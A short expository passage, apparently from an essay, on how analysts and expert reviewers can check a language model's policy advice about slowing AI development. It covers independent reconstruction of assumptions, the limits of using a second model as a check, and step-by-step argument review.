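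An analyst who hasn't seen the model's advice can catch errors without waiting for an outcome by working out an answer from the same briefing and recording every assumption and its source. If she estimates the halving time from the developer's past safety work and gets 6 months, her answer will differ from the model's and the reason will be easy to find. A second language model is a weaker check because it may have learned the same assumption from the same text.

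Experts can also review the argument behind the advice. They should do so step by step, since asking whether they agree with the recommendation mostly reveals what they already thought. Even careful discussion may not produce agreement. Karger and colleagues gave their two groups four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much. But reviewers who disagree about a slowdown can still agree that the case for it depends on detecting cheating, and that the model gave no evidence that anyone could detect it.
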